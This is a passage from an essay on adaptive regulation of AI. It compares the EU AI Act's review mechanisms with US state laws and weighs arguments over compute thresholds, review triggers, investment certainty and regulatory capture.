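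The study classifies the text of the laws, so a law can score well and still adapt slowly. For example, the indicators and institutions existed for the AI Act's first review, but little evidence was available. These laws are only partly to blame for the Commission's monopoly, because the EU treaties give the Commission the sole right to propose almost all legislation, but drafters could still have let national authorities demand a review.

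Two criticisms in Schrepel's shorter essay for Network Law Review do not match the Act. The essay treats proposals for revision as purely optional, but under Article 112 the Commission "shall, if necessary" submit them, so it must do so when it judges them necessary. The essay also says that the Commission can add high-risk uses but not remove them, whereas Article 7(3) allows removal.

### Four design principles

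Schrepel draws four principles from the comparison. The first is a modular structure, in which a law states which of its parts are essential. Technical standards could then change quickly, while changing core definitions would require a slower procedure with more safeguards.

Under the second, "distributed sensing", regulators would collect data continuously where possible. Providers of high-risk AI, for instance, would keep a data connection open to national enforcers, who could see how systems perform, how often incidents occur and how results differ between groups. Schrepel acknowledges that no such system can detect products that were never built because a rule discouraged them. Comparing countries with different rules, or asking founders and investors about projects they abandoned, would give partial evidence of these missing products.

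The third principle is to have several kinds of trigger:

- Member states representing at least 35 per cent of the EU's population could demand a review.
- Measured thresholds, such as a certain rate of harmful incidents or higher compliance costs than expected, would require one.
- Predefined emergencies would start a faster procedure.
- Scheduled reviews would continue, perhaps yearly for technical annexes, every three years for operational rules and every five for the core of a law.

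After a scheduled review, the regulator would have to propose a change or justify leaving the rule alone. Reaching a measured threshold would trigger a review, but the regulator would still decide whether and how to change the rule.

The fourth principle is institutional memory. Each law would have an expert body that keeps a public record of every change, along with the evidence and reasons for it. A separate board would examine all the EU's digital laws together every three years and look for conflicts between them.

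The third of the four responds most directly to the mismatch in the AI Act, because a measured trigger could force the Commission to re-examine the compute threshold before 2029. The duty to justify inaction would probably add less, because the Commission already explained at length in its first review why it was leaving the high-risk list unchanged. Its main reason was a lack of evidence. Better monitoring would have helped more, if the rules had been in force long enough to monitor.

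### Other proposals

Wiener has applied the idea to AI directly. In *Artificial General Intelligence and Existential Risk*, Wiener and Rowell (2025) look to climate policy for lessons about AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Besides regular review, their later paper, *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions*, recommends that regulators specify early any extreme effects a technology could have and use scenarios to prepare for them. Regulators should also expect the technology or its operators to react to a rule, for example by getting round it, and plan to cope with harms they fail to prevent.

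Other writers have proposed similar designs under different names. In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance*, Reuel and Undheim (2024) criticised "one-and-done" rules on disclosure, registration and risk management, and wanted governance to develop alongside the technology. They set out which activities governments, companies and others should share and which each should handle separately. They also warned that the approach could lead to too little oversight or to shallow rules. The paper came out as the EU was completing the AI Act, so it could not draw on experience of the Act's reviews.

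In a 2026 essay for The Regulatory Review, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser argue that learning should continue throughout the life of a rule, from first draft to revision. They add that regulators should examine how they learn as well as what they learn. An agency might find, for example, that it keeps consulting the same companies, or that its reviews always start too late to use new research. This is close to Bennear and Wiener's goal of regulatory learning, though the essay doesn't specify a review interval or trigger.

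*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (2026), which cites Schrepel's work, proposes technical sandboxes, in which developers test systems under a regulator's supervision, as a source of the evidence that adaptive regulation needs. The Commission also expects sandboxes to reveal gaps in the AI Act. Sandboxes could supply the kind of information that the first annual review badly needed, and could do so before a rule applies to everyone. However, the firms that volunteer may not be the ones that cause the most trouble.

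A proposal in JOLT Digest, the online companion to the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, goes further towards automatic adjustment. Legislators would pass laws now that contain several sets of rules, and which set took effect would depend on what AI turned out to do. That would save time in a crisis, but legislators would have to foresee the relevant effects and agree in advance on how to measure them.

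### California and New York

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. It also requires a narrow annual review, starting by 1 January 2027, in which the state's Department of Technology must assess whether the law's definitions of a "frontier model" and of the developers it covers still fit the technology. One of those definitions depends on a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's figure. The EU has no annual timetable for reviewing its threshold. The California department can only recommend changes, which the legislature can ignore.

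When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, she announced an agreement with legislators to create an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that would assess large AI developers and report every year. These reports could provide evidence for revising the law, but the reporting requirement alone would not oblige anyone to reconsider it.

### Choosing what to measure

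All these designs need a way to tell when AI has changed enough to justify different rules. Training compute is a convenient measure because developers can estimate it before training begins. But it is a poor guide to a model's ability when better methods let developers build a stronger model with the same compute. The AI Act partly allows for this by letting the Commission classify a model below the compute threshold as high-capability. A panel of 60 independent experts can advise the Commission, according to Uuk.

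A regulator could instead try to limit ability itself, but it would then need a way to measure ability. One possible measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage and gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next, then over *N* fragments

perplexity = exp[−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *pᵢ*].

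A model that always gives the correct fragment a probability of one tenth has a perplexity of 10, and one that always gives it one fifth has a perplexity of 5. Lower scores therefore mean better prediction. A limit would be a score that a company could not go below without showing that its safeguards were good enough.

However, perplexity would not measure some of the abilities that matter most to a regulator. Developers also train models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at writing software, for example, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became considerably more powerful.

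Any single measure that companies have a reason to game is likely to have a similar weakness. Adding tests of specific abilities, such as finding security flaws, would make evasion harder, though developers can train for those tests too. Whoever sets the limits would therefore need to review both the measures and the limits often enough to notice when models have improved in ways the measures do not record.

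## The argument for planned adaptation and the objections to it

The case for applying planned adaptive regulation to AI rests on four premises:

1. Regulators must act before they know enough to get the rules right.
2. Useful evidence will arrive later, and regulators will see it.
3. Reviews can keep pace with the technology.
4. The gains from revising a rule exceed the costs of changing it.

Uncertainty justifies planned adaptation only if the regulator will learn more in time to act on it. Otherwise, the regulator may as well decide once and save the cost of the reviews.

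### Regulators must act before they know enough

Experts disagree widely about AI's most extreme risks. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a 2023 study of experts' and forecasters' estimates of these risks, in which the 75th-percentile estimate was about 100 times the 25th-percentile estimate.

One response is to wait before regulating. Schrepel supports adaptive regulation but concedes that early rules, even adaptive ones, may stifle products that nobody can yet foresee. The EU legislated for general-purpose models barely two years after they reached the market. In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, but the Senate voted to drop the plan. Schrepel thinks a long ban on regulation would leave governments unable to respond when harm appears. A rule made too early does less lasting damage if officials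 can relax it.

Other critics want firmer limits now, because learning from experience only works if people can recover from the first mistakes. Koh and Sanguanmoo treat the development of a technology as irreversible, because once people have learned to build bombs, they will always know how. Eichler, the European medicines regulator, said at the London conference that regulators can generally recall a conventional medicine but may not be able to do the same with precision medicine, which includes therapies that alter a patient's genes. Similarly, a company can switch off an AI model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. Some computer scientists, including Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, have therefore called for AI that is provably beneficial or provably safe.

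Supporters of planned adaptation can reply that a regulator should start strict and relax the rule as evidence comes in. Oye described a version in which governments would fund research first, allow the uses that look most favourable, watch what happens and then adjust. Thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, returned to the market in this way, with a patient registry and close monitoring.

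Strict initial rules can also lead to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra of RAND argued that waiting for perfect self-driving cars would mean more deaths caused by human drivers in the meantime, and that using imperfect ones earlier would speed up learning. Her argument is persuasive for cars, because a single crash harms few people. It is much less persuasive if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe, because a small trial is a safe way to learn only if any harm stays within the trial. How strict the first rules are should therefore depend mostly on how severe and how reversible the worst plausible failure is.

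Politicians also seem unlikely to relax a strict rule on schedule. Europe's experience with fracking, the extraction of gas by fracturing rock, is discouraging. According to IRGC, France, Germany and Bulgaria banned or suspended it, and these decisions left little room for flexible approaches. Opponents also resisted exploratory wells, fearing that one well would lead to many. The few wells companies drilled in Europe gave regulators little of the information they needed.

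Schrepel argues that ordinary laws tend to stay strict because repealing a provision takes as much legislative work as passing it. Governments sometimes relax rules, as with American car standards and the EU's high-risk AI requirements, but new evidence of safety was not the main reason in either case. Starting with strict rules would probably work better if the law paid for trials and stated in advance which results would justify relaxing the rules.

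### Useful evidence will arrive, and regulators will see it

Holly Doremus, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks enthusiasm for adaptive management has grown faster than assessment of when it is useful. *Adaptive Management as an Information Problem* sets three conditions for using it: the missing knowledge must matter to the decision, managers must have a realistic chance of obtaining it in time, and they must be able to change course afterwards. Doremus also thinks agencies should explain why they expect the learning to justify its cost, and outside experts should check the larger programmes.

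Doremus writes about forests, rivers and wildlife, but the test applies equally well to AI rules. For instance, the European Commission's first review of the AI Act's high-risk requirements came too early to pass the test.

Doremus also assumes that managers have as much information as the people they regulate. This is often reasonable for public resources but not for AI, because developers train and test models on their own computers, and outsiders see only what the developers publish or what a law makes them hand over. Such laws can be hard to pass. Doremus notes that California did not directly monitor many diversions of scarce water, and that a bill to strengthen monitoring stalled when water users opposed it.

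#### A limit that moves with the regulator's own knowledge

Koh and Sanguanmoo, economists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ask what a regulator can do without knowing what a developer will learn, or how quickly. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the developer always wants to go further than the regulator does, possibly because other people bear part of any harm.

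Suppose, using invented figures, that one more step of development is worth 1 unit if the technology is safe. If it is harmful, the step does society 10 units of harm, of which the developer bears only 2. The developer expects to gain from going ahead if it is more than 67 per cent sure that the technology is safe. A regulator who counts all the harm would want to be 91 per cent sure. If months without an accident leave the developer 80 per cent sure, it will continue even though a regulator with the same belief would stop.

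The economists look for the policy with the best guaranteed result, whatever the developer turns out to learn. They find that a simple policy can achieve this, with a fixed fee to take part, no extra charge for further development, and a hard limit at which development stops. Below the limit, a developer that learns bad news can stop, and because the developer is keener to continue than the regulator, the regulator would want to stop then too. The hard limit stops a developer whose confidence is growing but still too weak to justify going on. A tax that rises steadily with development has no such limit, so under the model's assumptions the regulator's worst-case losses are unlimited.

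If the regulator is learning too, the best policy is an adaptive quota. The regulator adjusts the limit as its own confidence in the technology's safety rises or falls, and ignores increases in the developer's confidence. This is a good argument for combining firm limits with planned revision, since the regulator doesn't have to get the developer to reveal everything it knows. But the regulator does need its own experts and a way to measure development and make everyone stop at the limit. The model assumes that measurement and enforcement are possible, but both are difficult for AI.

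#### What a rule prevents

Even with full access to company data, a reviewer would not see the products that a rule prevented, a limit that Schrepel traces to the nineteenth-century economist Frédéric Bastiat. A reviewer who sees only the harm from existing products may therefore keep a rule that is too strict.

The benefits of a successful rule are also hidden, as they were for the strict rule in the earlier worked example. Critics can then cite the lack of disasters as proof that a safety test was unnecessary, so the missing evidence could bias a review in either direction. Schrepel adds that when a law prevents conduct in advance, courts decide fewer cases about it, which leaves less of a record of its effects.

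Comparing firms on either side of a legal threshold can recover some of this evidence. *Regulatory Trial and Error*, an essay in The Regulatory Review by Reeve Bull of ACUS, gives the example of a rule that exempts firms with annual revenue below $100 million. Firms with revenue of $99 million and $101 million are nearly identical, so any systematic difference in their behavior is probably due to the rule. The method needs many firms near the threshold. It might work for recruitment software, but probably not for the most capable models, which very few companies train.

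### Reviews can keep pace with the technology

Most of the EU's recent digital laws schedule reviews every three to five years, and AI can change a great deal in that time. In July 2025, the research group Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the top level of FrontierMath, its test of hard mathematics problems. The best score was then about 5 per cent. Fourteen months later, QbitAI (September 2026) reported in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version of the tier. The AI Act's four-year review cycle is more than three times as long as the period between those scores.

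Annual reviews can also fall behind. The European Commission closed the public consultation for its first annual review of the AI Act in the month Tier 4 launched. It published the review ten months later.

After a review, a regulator still has to change the rule. *Regulation by Adaptive Management* (Ruhl, 2005) cites a study of more than 390 federal rules that American agencies issued in late 2003. The agencies took an average of 322 days to get from a proposal to a final rule, and 472 days when they made significant changes along the way. The best FrontierMath score rose from about 5 to 97.6 per cent in less than 472 days. These averages also exclude the time an agency needs to study the problem before proposing anything.

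But a mathematics score does not show that a rule is out of date. A duty to report serious incidents can remain useful however capable models become, while a compute threshold or a list of dangerous abilities may become obsolete within months. Regulators could review such thresholds and lists often and the other rules less often, which is the purpose of the modular structure Schrepel recommends.

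Event-based triggers address the problem of speed more directly. A law could require a review as soon as a model passes a specified test. But if officials only begin their analysis then, they may still take more than a year to act. Wansley's *Cost-Benefit Analysis as a Commitment Device* proposes doing more of the work in advance. When an agency first analyses a rule, it would also commit to adopting a stricter version once a private party credibly shows that certain conditions hold. A company that sells safety technology, for example, would have a reason to produce that evidence.

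For AI, the agency could define in advance a dangerous ability and the safeguards developers must add when a model acquires it. This would work only for foreseen dangers. The agency would also need access to models before release, since developers may already be using a model internally by the time outsiders can test it. Wansley's version only tightens rules, so a regulator who starts strict would need a matching commitment to relax them.

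### The gains exceed the costs of change

#### Investment

Aaron Nielson, a scholar of administrative law, has defended rules that are hard to change. In a post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, he calls a rule "sticky" if an agency cannot undo or amend it quickly. Agencies often need private investment to achieve long-term goals, and Nielson (2018) argues in *Sticky Regulations* that companies invest more when they expect a rule to last long enough for them to recover their money. Slow procedures for changing rules can therefore help an agency by making its promises believable.

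Suppose, again with invented figures, that a laboratory for testing AI systems costs 10 million dollars to build and earns 3 million a year for as long as a rule requires the tests. Over five years it earns 15 million. If a review after two years has a 60 per cent chance of abolishing the rule, expected earnings fall to 9.6 million, which is less than the building cost, and nobody builds the laboratory. If the same review comes after four years, expected earnings are 13.2 million and the investment is worth making, but four years is a long time for an AI rule to go without review.

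The conflict is probably less severe for AI developers, who replace their models often and don't need a rule to stay fixed for decades. It is more serious for testing companies and for anyone building costly compliance systems.

In *Optimal Ossification*, Nielson (2018) argues that delay gives the public time to respond to important rules, and that people can lose confidence in law that changes too quickly. He does not claim that delay is always good or that every procedure is worth the burden it imposes. Slow procedures also do not guarantee stability. In *A Comment on Aaron Nielson’s Latest “Sticky Regulations” Article*, May notes that Nielson's later work on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike, focuses on the "zigzagging" of policy.

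#### Legal certainty

People also need to know what the law requires of them. Schrepel warns that a law officials can alter at will invites arbitrary enforcement, but argues that legal certainty does not require rules to stay the same. The EU's Court of Justice requires that people be able to know the exact extent of their obligations. Schrepel thinks a law can meet this standard if it specifies when reviews will happen, what will prompt a change and which procedure officials must follow.

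Schrepel compares such a law to traffic lights in Amsterdam that use sensors to detect waiting cyclists and adjust their timing. Road users cope well, and many do not know that the lights adapt. The comparison is weak, because a cyclist only has to see whether the light is red or green, while a company designing a product today has to know what the rules will be when the product is ready.

Ruhl, a law professor, identifies two ways in which adaptation can go wrong. "Volatility" is a large change soon after an agency's first decision, which suggests a flaw in its original analysis or its monitoring. "Drift" is a series of small changes that add up to a policy nobody ever properly considered. Ruhl wants legislatures to set clear boundaries, and an agency that crossed one would have to stop and reassess the policy from the beginning. An AI law could apply this idea, for instance, by letting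 a regulator move a compute threshold by a certain amount and requiring new legislation for anything larger.

Small companies may struggle most with changing rules because they have fewer lawyers to keep track of them. Schrepel answers that obsolete rules are expensive too, and that legislators can give small companies exemptions, simpler forms and longer transition periods. Small companies also gain the most when a review removes a useless requirement.

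#### Workload and lawsuits

Ruhl's main example shows how hard adaptation can be for an agency. American law generally forbids harming endangered animals, but the Fish and Wildlife Service can grant a landowner a permit in return for a conservation plan. In the 1990s the agency set out to run the programme adaptively. Environmental groups, worried about its flexibility and a lack of public participation, challenged the permits in court. The agency won some cases and lost others. In 1998, for example, a court found two permits for building in the habitat of the Alabama beach mouse defective. A lawyer who worked on permits told Ruhl that the agency had begun to "fret endlessly over the documents and records". Staff put more effort into defending the initial decision and less into learning from its results.

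Ruhl concludes that agencies can adapt only if legislatures give them the power, interest groups let them use it and courts resist second-guessing them. American AI rules would face similar lawsuits. The comparison has limits, because the agency negotiated its permits one at a time and opponents could challenge each of them. A single rule covering all large developers would give opponents fewer decisions to challenge, though the companies would have far more money to spend fighting it.

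Under the permit programme's "No Surprises" policy, the government also promised landowners that it would not impose extra duties on them if unforeseen problems arose. Environmental groups objected that this prevented adaptation. Ruhl thinks certainty for landowners and adaptation can coexist if a permit specifies in detail which changes the parties expect and what the landowner must do if they occur. One timber company's plan, covering 1.6 million acres, had 35 pages of such provisions. Making the same promise to AI developers would be risky, because the public would bear the consequences of any danger that nobody had listed.

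Doremus worries instead that officials can use adaptive management as an excuse to postpone politically controversial limits. An AI regulator could do the same by citing a future review as a reason not to act now. Doremus's proposed analysis would make this harder, since officials would have to say what they expected to learn and why it was worth waiting for.

#### Why neither side wants reviews

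Oye told the London conference why companies and regulators both tend to resist revision. Established firms have already succeeded under the existing rules, like predictability, and fear that revisions will only make rules stricter. Regulators don't want to give up standards they worked hard to win or undermine the reasons they gave for them. They also worry that frequent changes will look arbitrary and encourage calls for deregulation. Bull adds the "Ikea effect", people's tendency to overvalue things they made themselves.

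Agencies neglect reviews that could do more good than harm partly because the benefits go mostly to the public and to firms that do not exist yet, and neither group is likely to demand reviews. Oye looked to the US National Academies, universities, think tanks and specialised firms to press for them.

Reviews can also reopen a political bargain. Morgan warned that interest groups form around a policy and make it harder to change later. He suggested presenting policies as experiments from the start. Being honest about this would help, but a party that accepted a weak rule in return for a promised review may still feel cheated if the review changes nothing.

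Each review also gives companies another chance to capture the regulator, so that it serves the industry it oversees. The risk is greater in AI because the largest developers employ many of the people best able to judge the evidence. Koh and Sanguanmoo's result suggests that a regulator can guard against capture by relaxing a limit only when its own evidence has improved, however confident the developers are. Independent assessors and public data would help it do this. Leaving a rule alone does not prevent capture, since companies can still lobby over how officials interpret and enforce it.

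#### Planned change or crisis

IRGC replies to worries about instability that change will come anyway, because a fixed rule fits current conditions less and less until its costs or a disaster force an abrupt overhaul. Oye noted that crises have sometimes produced lasting systems for learning, as the 1953 floods did in the Netherlands. Other crises led to piecemeal or late reforms, and Oye listed NASA's response to the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger among the failures. Governments can also overreact, and Oye cited the shutdown of nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident as an example of the backlash that can follow permissive regulation.

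A scheduled review gives companies time to prepare and officials time to collect evidence, but companies can predict the date of a decision more easily than its content. American carmakers, for example, saw the EPA reach opposite conclusions 15 months apart. If a disaster happens between reviews, legislators will probably still rush to respond, but they will have better data if someone has been collecting it all along.
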